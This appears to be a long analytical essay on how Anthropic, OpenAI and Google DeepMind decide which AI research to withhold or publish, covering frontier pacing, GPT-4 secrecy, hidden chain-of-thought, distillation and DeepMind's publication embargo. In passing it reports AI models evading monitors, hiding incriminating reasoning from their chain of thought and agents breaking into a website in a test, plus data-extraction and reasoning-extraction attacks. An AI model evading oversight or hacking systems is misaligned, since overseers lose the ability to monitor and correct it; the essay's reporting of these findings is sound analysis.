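Anthropic doesn't say which capabilities research it might publish as an exception. The rule as written would be consistent with publishing a result that everyone already knows, one that matters so much for safety that the company accepts some faster progress in capabilities, or one that makes Anthropic look good.

The researcher who described the case-by-case review declined to elaborate, saying it would not be responsible to discuss in detail what Anthropic regards as safe to publish. This reason has some merit, because other labs would learn where to look from a list of the techniques Anthropic is withholding, and even a list of sensitive topics might give them a useful hint.

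But this justifies keeping only the details secret. Anthropic could say who sits on the review and whether anyone from outside takes part. It could describe the considerations in general terms, as OpenAI did for GPT-2 when it listed the likelihood of replication and the effort misuse would require. It could also give an old example that no longer matters. Training methods go out of date quickly, so a company that withheld one in 2022 could probably describe the decision a few years later with little risk.

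Without such information, outsiders can judge the rule only by what Anthropic publishes. They can't learn much from the absence of papers on, say, cheaper training, because they don't know how many such papers Anthropic's researchers could have written.

### The dispute over staying behind the frontier

In the 2023 document, Anthropic says that it must work with frontier models, that it generally keeps capabilities research private and that it is careful with demonstrations. Releasing the best model in the world would be compatible with all three statements. The document does not promise that Anthropic won't push the frontier forward, although some people understood the company to have promised this.

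The evidence for the promise is what people recall of private conversations. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, had the impression after talking to Amodei that the company had committed not to advance the frontier meaningfully with a launch. The pseudonymous writer Gwern remembers a long discussion with Amodei in late October 2022. He recalls a policy that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would release only second-best ones and wait for somebody else to move first.

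Amodei's public remarks were vaguer. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that Anthropic had not caused the recent acceleration. On a podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, he said that Anthropic should not be "racing ahead" and should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". Listeners could easily take this to mean that Anthropic planned to stay slightly behind, though he did not quite say so. Meanwhile, Anthropic predicted in a leaked pitch to investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

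The argument broke out in March 2024, when Anthropic launched Claude 3 and presented it as better than its competitors. Critics said the company had either exaggerated or broken its word. Defenders answered that Claude 3 was roughly level with models OpenAI had already released, so it had not advanced the frontier much. An Anthropic employee said he had never understood the strategy as a promise to stay behind, even before he joined. He said the company had at first tried to think carefully about when to release models, and later relied on its Responsible Scaling Policy. That policy, from September 2023, allows Anthropic to build more powerful models only if its safety measures keep up.

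The recollections deserve some weight because two people who spoke to Amodei separately describe much the same policy. Gwern also points out that the first two versions of Claude were consistent with it, since Claude 2 was clearly weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. This makes it likely that Amodei said something reassuring about the frontier. It is weaker evidence that he made a commitment, because his listeners may have remembered a description of current strategy as a lasting promise. The investor pitch doesn't settle whether he made one either, because Anthropic might have hoped to be far ahead of newcomers while staying level with OpenAI, although that is a strained reading of "anyone".

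Anthropic has since pushed the frontier, whatever it intended in 2022. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that some of the Claude models it had released that year had done so, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. People who supported or joined Anthropic because they expected it to stay behind the frontier have a fair complaint if the company knew of that expectation and didn't correct it, but they can't cite a sentence in the 2023 document that it violated.

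### Slowing down in 2026

The 2023 document was still on Anthropic's website in 2026. In his November essay, Amodei restated the part of the policy about what Anthropic does publish. He wrote that Anthropic had planned from the start to publish its safety techniques so that other companies could adopt them, and to publish detailed analyses of risk to help society oversee AI.

Amodei's thinking about speed had changed more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the website Hugging Face during a test that summer. He wanted governments and companies to coordinate the slowdown.

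In the same essay, he wrote that slowing down had made "little sense" in 2023, because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of that time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This view is hard to reconcile with a rule, adopted no later than 2023, whose sole purpose was to avoid speeding up AI development. If extra time was of little use then, Anthropic gained little safety by withholding its methods.

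There are two ways to reconcile them. First, declining to help competitors go faster is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping work, so it may have been worthwhile even for a small benefit. Second, a method that Anthropic kept secret in 2023 might still have been secret in 2026, when by Amodei's account time had become valuable, so the rule could have helped Anthropic then. That depends on competitors not finding the method themselves during those three years, and Anthropic has given no evidence about whether they did.

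Anthropic has also begun to apply its concern about acceleration to training. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei disclosed a training delay in his November essay. This goes further than what Anthropic did in 2022, when it trained Claude and then kept it from the public, because until a model is trained, it can't leak and its makers can't use it to build the next one.

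### Publishing the measurements

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic published a chart of its models' pretraining loss, information that AI labs usually keep private. The chart appeared in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). Jared Kaplan is a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer.

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8. A better model gives the right tokens higher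 probabilities, so both numbers are lower.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already published the same measure for OpenAI's models on 22 November and proposed that labs use it to set common limits. Each lab would commit to staying within a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki as saying that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this concern. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thanked him and said that OpenAI had shared more than Anthropic.

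Kaplan agreed that loss is an excellent research tool but doubted that it would work well as the basis for a limit, because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. He added that a lab could game the measure, and that a limit on loss would push labs to put more of their effort into reinforcement learning.

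According to another Chinese report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan's charts run from the first Claude in 2023 to three unreleased internal models from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, on a combined measure of ability.

This disclosure doesn't break the 2023 rule, since Kaplan published results but not the research that produced them. It is harder to reconcile with the caution about demonstrations, because competitors now know that a model well beyond anything Anthropic sells is possible, and roughly when Anthropic built it. In 2022 the company withheld such a model partly to avoid sending that signal. In 2026 it judged that the figures would help labs agree on limits, which, if adopted, might slow the race more than the signal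 would speed it up.

McCandlish also disclosed that day that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and some took far fewer. Lawmakers have used that number as a threshold for regulating powerful models, so a rule based on it alone could miss some of the best ones. IT之家 reports that Anthropic had been recommending a threshold a tenth as high since June.

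McCandlish said that labs usually keep these numbers secret for competitive reasons. He accepted that publishing them would do Anthropic some commercial harm, but thought the issue had become too important for secrecy. Pachocki also described the harm as commercial. Anthropic's 2023 rule concerned research methods, and its only stated reason was acceleration, so McCandlish did not contradict it. He did confirm that competition also affects what the leading labs withhold.

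He attributed the low numbers partly to better algorithms, which he said had produced many recent gains alongside more computing. He also believed that Anthropic trained its models more efficiently than its competitors, though he couldn't see their data. The 2023 document lists efficiency research as an example of work that Anthropic generally doesn't publish. If he is right, the rule covers a larger share of the research that drives progress than it did in 2023, and the methods behind that progress have become more valuable to the company.

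Outsiders began drawing conclusions within a day. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, considered this bad for proposed international agreements that would limit AI by monitoring large computing centres. One proposal, Plan A, would make advances in algorithms public, on the theory that nobody could exploit them without computers that inspectors already monitor. If a dangerous model needs less computing than people thought, a secret project could train one on unmonitored machines, and publishing the algorithms would help it do so.

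Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied to backslashN that McCandlish had spoken only of "most" models, so the strongest ones might still have needed more. He also guessed from the loss charts that both Anthropic and OpenAI were probably continuing to pretrain older models instead of always starting afresh, and that Anthropic had found improvements equivalent to about three times as much computing. He may be wrong, but competitors can make better guesses by comparing the same charts with their own training data.

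## OpenAI's GPT-4 report and competition as a stated reason, 2023

On 14 March 2023, six days after Anthropic published its rule, OpenAI announced GPT-4 but declined to explain how it had built the model, naming competition as one of the reasons. GPT-4 takes in text and images and writes text. OpenAI's 98-page report was mostly about what the model could do, such as score in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam.

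In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), a single sentence covers everything the company left out. "Given both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models like GPT-4, OpenAI wrote, it would give no further details about:

- the architecture, including the size of the model
- the hardware
- the amount of computing used in training
- the construction of the dataset
- the training method
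- anything "similar".

The word "further" refers to the report's two preceding sentences, in which OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 is a transformer trained first to predict the next token, using public and licensed data, and then with RLHF. Most large language models of the time roughly fitted that description.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI had given only safety and security as reasons to publish less. In the GPT-4 report it put competition first.

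### More secrecy than with GPT-2

OpenAI had at least described GPT-2. With GPT-4 it withheld most of the description too.

| Layer | GPT-2, February 2019 | GPT-4, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Published | Published |
| Number of parameters | Published | Withheld |
| How OpenAI collected the data | Described in the paper | Withheld |
| The dataset | Withheld | Withheld |
| Weights | Smallest model only | Withheld |

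A published description of how a model was trained makes it easier to copy. The two students who copied GPT-2 in 2019 collected their web pages by the method in OpenAI's paper, and they knew how large a model to train. Anyone trying to copy GPT-4 had to guess both the data collection method and the size. OpenAI had promised to revisit its GPT-2 decision at a set time, but it made no such promise for GPT-4. The report's list of omissions doesn't include the weights, presumably because OpenAI had already withheld GPT-3's and few people expected it to release GPT-4's.

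OpenAI did publish one finding about how it built GPT-4. It had predicted some of the model's results from training runs that used between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the computing. It predicted the final loss with the scaling law L(C) = aCᵇ + c, where C is the amount of computing, c is the loss that no amount of computing would remove, and b is negative, so the loss falls as C grows. OpenAI fitted this formula to the small runs and found that it accurately predicted GPT-4's loss. The published chart shows computing only relative to GPT-4's, so readers can see that the method worked but not how much computing OpenAI used.

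OpenAI argued that predicting a model's abilities in advance is important for safety. But a rival can also learn from the same result that a much larger model is likely to repay the investment. A lab mainly worried about speeding up AI would have had some reason to withhold that result.

### What OpenAI's leaders said

The day after the launch, The Verge published Vincent's interview with Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist (*OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*). Sutskever said that GPT-4 had taken nearly everyone at OpenAI a very long time to build and that many companies wanted to do the same. He said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for withholding details, but he expected that to change once models became powerful enough for someone to do great harm with them quite easily.

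This is the best evidence of why OpenAI withheld details about GPT-4 in 2023, since a lab has little to gain from admitting that commercial reasons came first. Safety concerns alone might still have been enough for OpenAI to withhold them.

When Vincent asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, Sutskever answered, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He said that open-sourcing AGI makes no sense if it is going to be unbelievably potent. His answer is odd because in his 2016 email he had treated openness as a temporary strategy.

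Sutskever's answer also doesn't distinguish between a model's weights and its description. Nobody can run a model from its description, but a competitor could use the description to build a similar model. His safety argument can therefore apply to the description, but only for people who can afford to train a model.

Vincent also raised legal risk as a possible reason, which OpenAI had not mentioned. Companies train language models on text from the web, which probably includes copyrighted work, and several makers of image generators already faced lawsuits over their data. Sutskever replied that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He did not reply when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could say definitively that the data included no pirated material.

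In February 2023, a few weeks before GPT-4's launch, Altman wrote in a footnote to OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the company's original thinking about openness had been wrong. He said OpenAI had moved from believing it should "release everything" to working out how to safely share the benefits of its systems and access to them. His account overstates how open OpenAI had been, because its founders had encouraged publication without promising to publish everything. Altman doesn't mention competition in the footnote.

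In the main text Altman called for "great scrutiny of all efforts attempting to build AGI" and said major governments should have insight into the largest training runs. OpenAI then did not disclose how much computing power it had used to train GPT-4. This didn't contradict Altman, since OpenAI could have told governments privately, but it left the public with little to scrutinise.

Sutskever predicted that within a few years it would be obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI was unwise. Less than two years later, Altman disagreed. Asked on Reddit about releasing weights, he wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history", but that not all his colleagues shared this view (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI released the gpt-oss weights in August 2025.

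### The promise to consult outsiders

Instead of publishing further technical details, OpenAI planned to give them to more outside parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against "the scientific value of further transparency". Scientific value is in effect a third criterion for deciding what to publish, and the only one of the three that favours publishing. The plan to seek advice suggests that OpenAI had not settled how to weigh them.

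It is unclear whether OpenAI kept this promise. It didn't say who the outside parties would be or when they would see the details, or commit to publishing their advice, so it could have consulted them privately. Sutskever told Vincent that some academic and research institutions had access to OpenAI's systems, but a researcher can test a model without learning how its developer built it. If OpenAI did consult outside parties, their advice did not soon make it much more open. In 2024, researchers at Stanford University still recorded the licence status of GPT-4's training data as "Not disclosed".

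### Whether outsiders could check the results

Vice's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy* reported growing criticism from AI researchers that the GPT-4 report was not open in any meaningful way. The paper *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) said the report lacked "almost all of the details" needed to understand the model's design.

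Researchers could still give GPT-4 the same exams and compare scores, but they could not check whether the questions were in its training data. OpenAI found that some were, so it ran each exam again without them and reported the lower of the two scores. It also found that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of test problems, had been accidentally included in the training data, and it dropped those results. GPT-4 scored 92% on a set of school mathematics questions, but OpenAI had included some of that set's practice material in the training data. Readers know all this only because OpenAI reported it, and nobody without the data can repeat its checks, however careful they were.

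Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI told Vincent that people need to know what a language model learned from to judge where it will fail. As a comparison, he said he wouldn't trust a self-driving car that had never trained in snow. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, accepted that OpenAI had every right as a business to keep its methods secret, but he asked how outside researchers were supposed to suggest fixes when the model went wrong.

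In OpenAI's defence, the public mostly needs to know how a model behaves, and OpenAI does publish a lot about that. It released GPT-4 with a system card, a document describing a model's risks and what the developer has done to reduce them, after experts in various fields had tried to make the model misbehave. System cards have since become much longer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when told to try. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, two of the outside testers OpenAI lists, examined the model's alignment. Someone deciding whether to trust GPT-6 Astra with a company's files will learn more from those findings than from a parameter count.

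But the results of safety tests can depend on how the developer trained the model. If OpenAI trains a model on situations that resemble a test, a good score may show only that the model learned the test. OpenAI seems to accept this, because six days after publishing the card it added an explanation of which alignment tests it had built after training and how training related to one of the others. OpenAI can supply such details without publishing its full training method, but outsiders have to rely on the company to know which details matter.

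Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought that OpenAI had good reasons for secrecy but that individual companies should not make such decisions. She wanted independent third parties to play a larger part in them.

### Two reasons for one decision

OpenAI cited "both" competition and safety but didn't say whether either would have been enough alone. If competition was the deciding reason, OpenAI could publish the details once its rivals had caught up, but if it feared misuse, it would want to know even then whether the details still made harm easier.

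A competitor can use a model's size and the amount of computing used to train it to judge how much to spend, but these figures are of almost no use to a criminal who can't afford to train a model. Preventing misuse therefore hardly explains why OpenAI withheld them. Concern about accelerating AI development does explain it, but a commercial motive would lead to the same secrecy. The training method is harder to assign to one reason, since details of the safety training might help someone undo it. OpenAI could have given a reason for each item it withheld without revealing any of them.

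The same difficulty arose with o1, which writes out a long chain of thought while it works on a problem. In *Learning to reason with LLMs*, dated 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced that users would see only a summary of this text. It said it had weighed several factors, including user experience, "competitive advantage" and the option of monitoring the chain of thought.

OpenAI explained only the monitoring at length. It hoped to read the chain of thought for signs that the model was, for example, manipulating a user. The model has to write freely for this to work, so OpenAI could not train the chain of thought to comply with its policies or please users. The resulting text might be objectionable, and OpenAI did not want users to see it.

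This is a good reason not to polish the text, but a weaker reason to hide it, since OpenAI could have shown the raw version with a warning. OpenAI might reply that user complaints would then have pushed it into cleaning up the text, which is plausible, but it didn't make that argument. Competition is a more direct reason to hide the text, because rivals can train their own models on the raw version. OpenAI printed several complete examples in the announcement, so it was evidently willing to show what the reasoning looked like, but not to supply it in bulk. Willison complained in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* that developers had to pay for reasoning they couldn't read.

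### Distillation becomes a safety issue

Training one model on another's output is called distillation. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, testified in the US Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had accused Chinese companies of it. They considered it a breach of contract because the aim was to train competing models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also argues in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that distillation is a safety risk because a copy can reproduce a model's abilities without its safeguards.

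By November 2026, OpenAI gave safety as its main reason for hiding its models' exact reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* begins with a section called "Why distillation is a safety issue" and goes on to discuss hacking and national security. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the company also listed stronger protection against distillation among the safety highlights of its newest system card, and he welcomes this.

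OpenAI supported the argument with an experiment, summarised in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026). The company trained small "student" models on coding and defensive security tasks, and those that learned from exact reasoning did better than those that learned from summaries. OpenAI also reported that attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra but 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei objected that people who run AI agents need to see the reasoning, because it is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong.

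The experiment supports both the safety reason and the commercial one, because a student model that codes better after training on OpenAI's reasoning is more dangerous if misused and also a better rival product. The safety reason has clearly become stronger since 2024, because GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated as Critical for hacking, but the restriction predates that danger. The monitoring reason may have become weaker, because OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information there. OpenAI still calls preserving chain-of-thought monitoring a core goal.

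### What OpenAI disclosed about training in 2026

The GPT-6 Astra card has a three-paragraph section on data and training. In it, OpenAI wrote that it trained the model on "diverse datasets", filtered them, partly to reduce personal information, and used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason. It gave no model size, amount of computing or source of data in that section. In 2025, OpenAI had said slightly more about the data for o3 and o4-mini. It named the public internet, outside partners, and its own users, trainers and researchers as sources, in a sentence quoted in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*.

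OpenAI withheld details of GPT-4's hardware. When it launched GPT-6 Astra, however, it said it had trained the model on more than 100,000 specialised chips in Texas, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. Readers can't calculate the total computing from that number without knowing how long the chips ran, but it does make the company look formidable.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which European law requires, is the fullest account of the training data. In it, OpenAI disclosed using more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and over a million hours each of audio and video. Each amount falls in the form's top range, which has no upper limit. The sources included Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), pages collected by OpenAI's own crawler, conversations from ChatGPT and Codex, and material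 written by its earlier models. OpenAI apparently considered these broad categories neither too dangerous nor too valuable to publish once the law required it. It did not name the private datasets or the individual websites.

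## Google DeepMind's reported embargo on strategic papers, 2025

On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding some papers back for six months to protect its position in generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other material. The policy became public because some of the lab's scientists talked to the newspaper, whereas OpenAI had named competition as a reason for secrecy in its own report on GPT-4.

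### What the scientists reported

The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). They said stricter vetting and extra bureaucracy had made it harder to publish. Márquez writes in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* that the embargo applies to generative-AI papers the lab considers "strategic". Researchers also need several approvals to publish, according to Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).

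Published accounts don't define "strategic", but they indicate what the lab is reluctant to release. Three former scientists mentioned studies that could help competitors or show Google's Gemini models to be weaker than rivals such as GPT-4. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that the lab stopped some papers altogether, including unflattering comparisons. Unlike a new training method, which could help a rival build a better model, such a comparison could only help it sell the model it already has.

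The scientists also alleged that DeepMind had held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models (Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*). According to ITdaily, the lab didn't want to appear "hostile". Protecting a lead can't explain this decision, since the paper would have embarrassed a competitor. DeepMind may have feared that OpenAI would publish attacks on Gemini in return.

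If DeepMind did block a paper of this kind, it was not following a blanket rule. In 2023 its researchers published a way to extract parts of ChatGPT's training data by prompting it to repeat a word endlessly. They told OpenAI about the flaw on 30 August and made it public after OpenAI had patched it. The lab may have become stricter, or it may have objected to something specific in the later paper.

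### What DeepMind has confirmed

DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). It also said that it still shares hundreds of papers a year (TipRanks, *Google's DeepMind Tightens AI Research Release amid AI Competition*). According to a blog summary, joshuaberkowitz.us' *Shifting Tides*, the company also argued that researchers waste less effort under the new rules because they learn early what they will be able to publish.

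The argument about wasted effort has some merit, because a researcher would much rather learn that a topic is off limits before starting a paper than after finishing it. But the argument also implies that some topics are off limits however good the work is.

The company has therefore confirmed that it changed its policy and, according to Investing.com's summary, is balancing research against "strategic and competitive interests". The six-month period, the number of approvals and the blocked papers come only from the scientists' accounts. Seven sources is a good number for a story of this kind, but the former employees among them may have left with a grievance, and the individual allegations each come from fewer than seven people.

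Hassabis has since supported the scientists' account of the motive. In January 2026 he told a reporter that commercial pressure meant some things "can't be shared quite as openly anymore", which he called a shame but understandable (Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). He was talking about AI companies in general and didn't mention an embargo.

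### Google's "sensitive topics" review, 2020

The reported reluctance to publish research that makes Gemini look bad has a better-documented precedent at Google Research, a separate division from DeepMind. Google already checked its scientists' papers for things like trade secrets. In 2020, apparently in June, it added a review for "sensitive topics". Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before starting work on dozens of subjects, including China, the oil industry, religion, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services. Reuters learned this from internal web pages and interviews, and Insurance Journal reprinted its story as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020).

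Reuters found three papers that Google's reviewers had asked authors to soften. One was about systems that recommend videos and other content. A senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but not to hide from the real challenges. The draft warned that such systems can promote disinformation and unfair results, but the published version says they can promote accurate information and fairness. The authors also removed every reference to Google's products. In another paper, the authors toned down a remark about Google Translate's mistakes.

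The third paper showed that language models can repeat personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. Authors and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails about the paper. Nicholas Carlini, one of the authors, later wrote to hundreds of colleagues about what he called "deeply insidious" edits by Google's lawyers. They had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and removed the finding about copyrighted content, according to BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021), another Reuters story. Google answered that it had no objection to the topic and that its lawyers had corrected legal terms used inaccurately. That could explain why they would remove a word like "breach", but not why they replaced "concerns", which isn't a legal term.

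Google published all three papers but withheld particular findings and admissions from them. Outsiders could not have noticed these omissions without the drafts.

At a staff meeting in February 2021, Google Research's managers promised to improve the sensitive-topics review. They were testing a questionnaire to assess each project's risks, and expected most papers to need no extra vetting. Jeff Dean, who ran the division, conceded that the review "is and was confusing".

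### The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper

By then Google was in a much more public dispute over a paper by Timnit Gebru, who led its ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* surveys the risks of large language models, a kind of model Google used in its search engine. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarises a draft, which covers the energy and money used in training, abuse and bias in datasets too large to check, the research effort drawn away from other approaches, and how easily fluent text can fool people.

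Google's reviewers approved the paper in October 2020, a day after the authors submitted it for review (Vice). In late November an executive, Megan Kacholia, ordered Gebru to retract it or remove her name and those of several colleagues. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) reconstructs what followed. Kacholia gave Gebru's manager a list of the paper's supposed faults but told him to read it to Gebru rather than send it. Gebru replied with six pages asking how she might revise the paper. She then offered to remove her name if Google revealed who had reviewed the work and made future reviews more transparent. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave once her team was ready. Google rejected the offer and ended her employment immediately. She says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned.

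Dean told colleagues that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication". He objected that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that reviewers should have had two weeks to assess it. Other evidence weakens both objections. Staff who supported Gebru published figures showing that most reviews took place just before the deadline and 41% after it. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. The draft cited 128 works, including some on efficiency and bias.

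Dean later complained more specifically that the paper used an environmental figure that was wrong by a factor of nearly a hundred. Gebru defended the citation. Even if Dean was right, she and her co-authors could have corrected the figure in an afternoon, and she had asked for guidance on revisions.

Reuters could not establish whether the paper had gone through the sensitive-topics review. Google didn't prevent its publication, because two of the six authors worked elsewhere. It appeared online in January 2021 without Google's name and with one author listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". If a DeepMind team writes a paper on Gemini entirely in-house, it has no outside co-author who could publish it.

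### Papers after products, 2023

Two years later, Google's concern had shifted from embarrassment to competition. OpenAI had just released ChatGPT, which was built on the transformer, a design that eight researchers published in 2017, when Google was sharing such work freely.

In a January 2023 interview for Time's *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution*, Hassabis hinted at a change. He said the lab had to start thinking about "freeloaders", including nation states, who read other people's research without contributing any. He also warned that AI would soon make tools that could deeply damage civilisation. His remark about freeloaders could therefore express a security worry that a hostile government might misuse a paper, or a commercial worry that a start-up might use it to sell a better chatbot.

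Dean was clearer the next month, when he told Google Research's staff that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers, and that Google would from then on share papers only after turning the work into products. The Washington Post reported this in May 2023, citing two people with knowledge of the meeting, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. Dean had previously run the division rather like a university, and it had published almost 500 studies since 2019.

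Dean's rule was in one respect harsher than the six-month embargo reported in 2025, because a paper on a method that never became a product might never be published. ITdaily attributes the lab's stricter policy to DeepMind's merger with Google's Brain team, which Dean had overseen. It is unclear whether the embargo replaced Dean's rule or DeepMind wrote it from scratch.

### A clock instead of a hazard review

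An embargo and a hazard review can both keep a lab from publishing a paper. In a hazard review, the lab considers what harm a reader could do with the paper. If there is none, it can publish the next day, and if there is too much, it may never publish. At DeepMind such questions belong to the Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews ethics and safety assessments, according to Google DeepMind (2025). DeepMind's reported embargo requires no judgment about harm and lasts six months whether the paper is harmless or alarming.

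Suppose one DeepMind team finds a way to train a model that costs 20% less, and another finds a phrase that makes every chatbot give instructions for poisons. Withholding the training method for six months makes sense if the aim is to protect a lead. By then DeepMind has used it in a new model, and competitors may have found something similar. For the phrase, six months is arbitrary. If chatbot makers can block it in a week, the rest of the embargo needlessly delays other researchers who could study the flaw. If nobody can block it, the phrase will be just as dangerous when the embargo ends.

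The fixed period therefore suggests a commercial purpose even without the scientists' testimony. One advantage of the embargo over most of the labs' other forms of secrecy is that everyone inside knows when it ends. OpenAI, by contrast, set no date for publishing the details of GPT-4.

### Whether six months could serve safety

A fixed delay can still make people safer if someone uses the time to prepare a defence, as OpenAI did after DeepMind researchers warned it about their attack on ChatGPT. That delay worked because OpenAI could fix the flaw and learned of it at the start. Under an embargo on strategic papers, people outside the lab who might prepare a defence don't know there is anything to defend against. For the embargo to protect people in the same way, DeepMind would have to tell them privately and be able to extend the delay if the defence was late.

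DeepMind would also need to exempt safety research that other labs could use, or at least review it quickly. The reported embargo applies to strategic papers, and a paper on a good safety technique may well count as strategic, since companies want to buy models they can trust.

A more promising reason for the lab to withhold papers is that publishing them could speed up AI progress. Hassabis told Albergotti that slower progress "may be a good thing" because society has much to sort out before AGI arrives. Albergotti says the retreat from open research is helping to slow progress, as are shortages of components such as memory chips. On this view, DeepMind's commercial secrecy has the side effect of giving everyone a little more time.

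The embargo's effect may be small. After the first six months, papers come out at the old rate again, each half a year late. Rivals get the ideas six months later, but they get just as many unless the lab blocks papers outright. DeepMind's own engineers can use the results immediately, so the delay doesn't slow the lab and its lead grows. A longer lead helps safety only if the lab uses some of the extra time to be more careful, for example by testing a model for longer before release. Neither DeepMind nor the scientists have described such an arrangement.

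Researchers who leave a lab can't take a draft with them, but they know which ideas worked. Staff at leading labs usually tell Albergotti that researchers change employers so often that secrecy hardly affects progress and the labs might as well publish. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, Nolan reports, citing the data company Zeki. If the embargo also makes researchers more likely to leave, it could speed up the transfer of ideas that it is supposed to delay.

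### Slower science, damaged careers and missing results

Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, suspects a link between DeepMind's tighter publication rules and its trouble keeping staff, and told Nolan that the two coincided. In the second quarter of 2023 the lab hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026 it hired about two. A scientist quoted by the Financial Times called a ban on publishing a "career killer", and ITdaily reports that some people left because of it. Researchers depend on papers to show other employers what they can do, and a six-month wait is long enough for someone else to publish first and take the credit.

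The timing alone is weak evidence. Former and current staff also told Nolan about rivals' large cash offers, shares in companies about to go public, low morale and the lab's turn towards products. The publication rules are part of that turn, so nobody can neatly separate their effect from that of the other factors.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that the restrictions would slow progress across the field. She found it hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something as important as AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. AlphaFold is not an ideal example, because the reported embargo concerns generative AI and DeepMind had restricted AlphaFold 3 a year earlier without one. Márquez reports a better example from a current DeepMind researcher, who could not imagine the lab releasing the transformer paper today. If that is right, the loss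 to science could be very large, but nobody could measure it because it would consist of discoveries that other people never got to make.

The scientists complained about which papers DeepMind withholds, so its reply that it publishes hundreds a year doesn't address their complaint. The lab clearly still publishes on a wide range of topics, including attacks. Its *Publications* page, which the lab describes as a selection, listed 269 items at the end of November 2026. Recent ones deal with video models, writing assistants and a way to steal data through a hidden flaw in a model's design. However, the number and range of published papers don't show whether the lab is withholding those most valuable to competitors.

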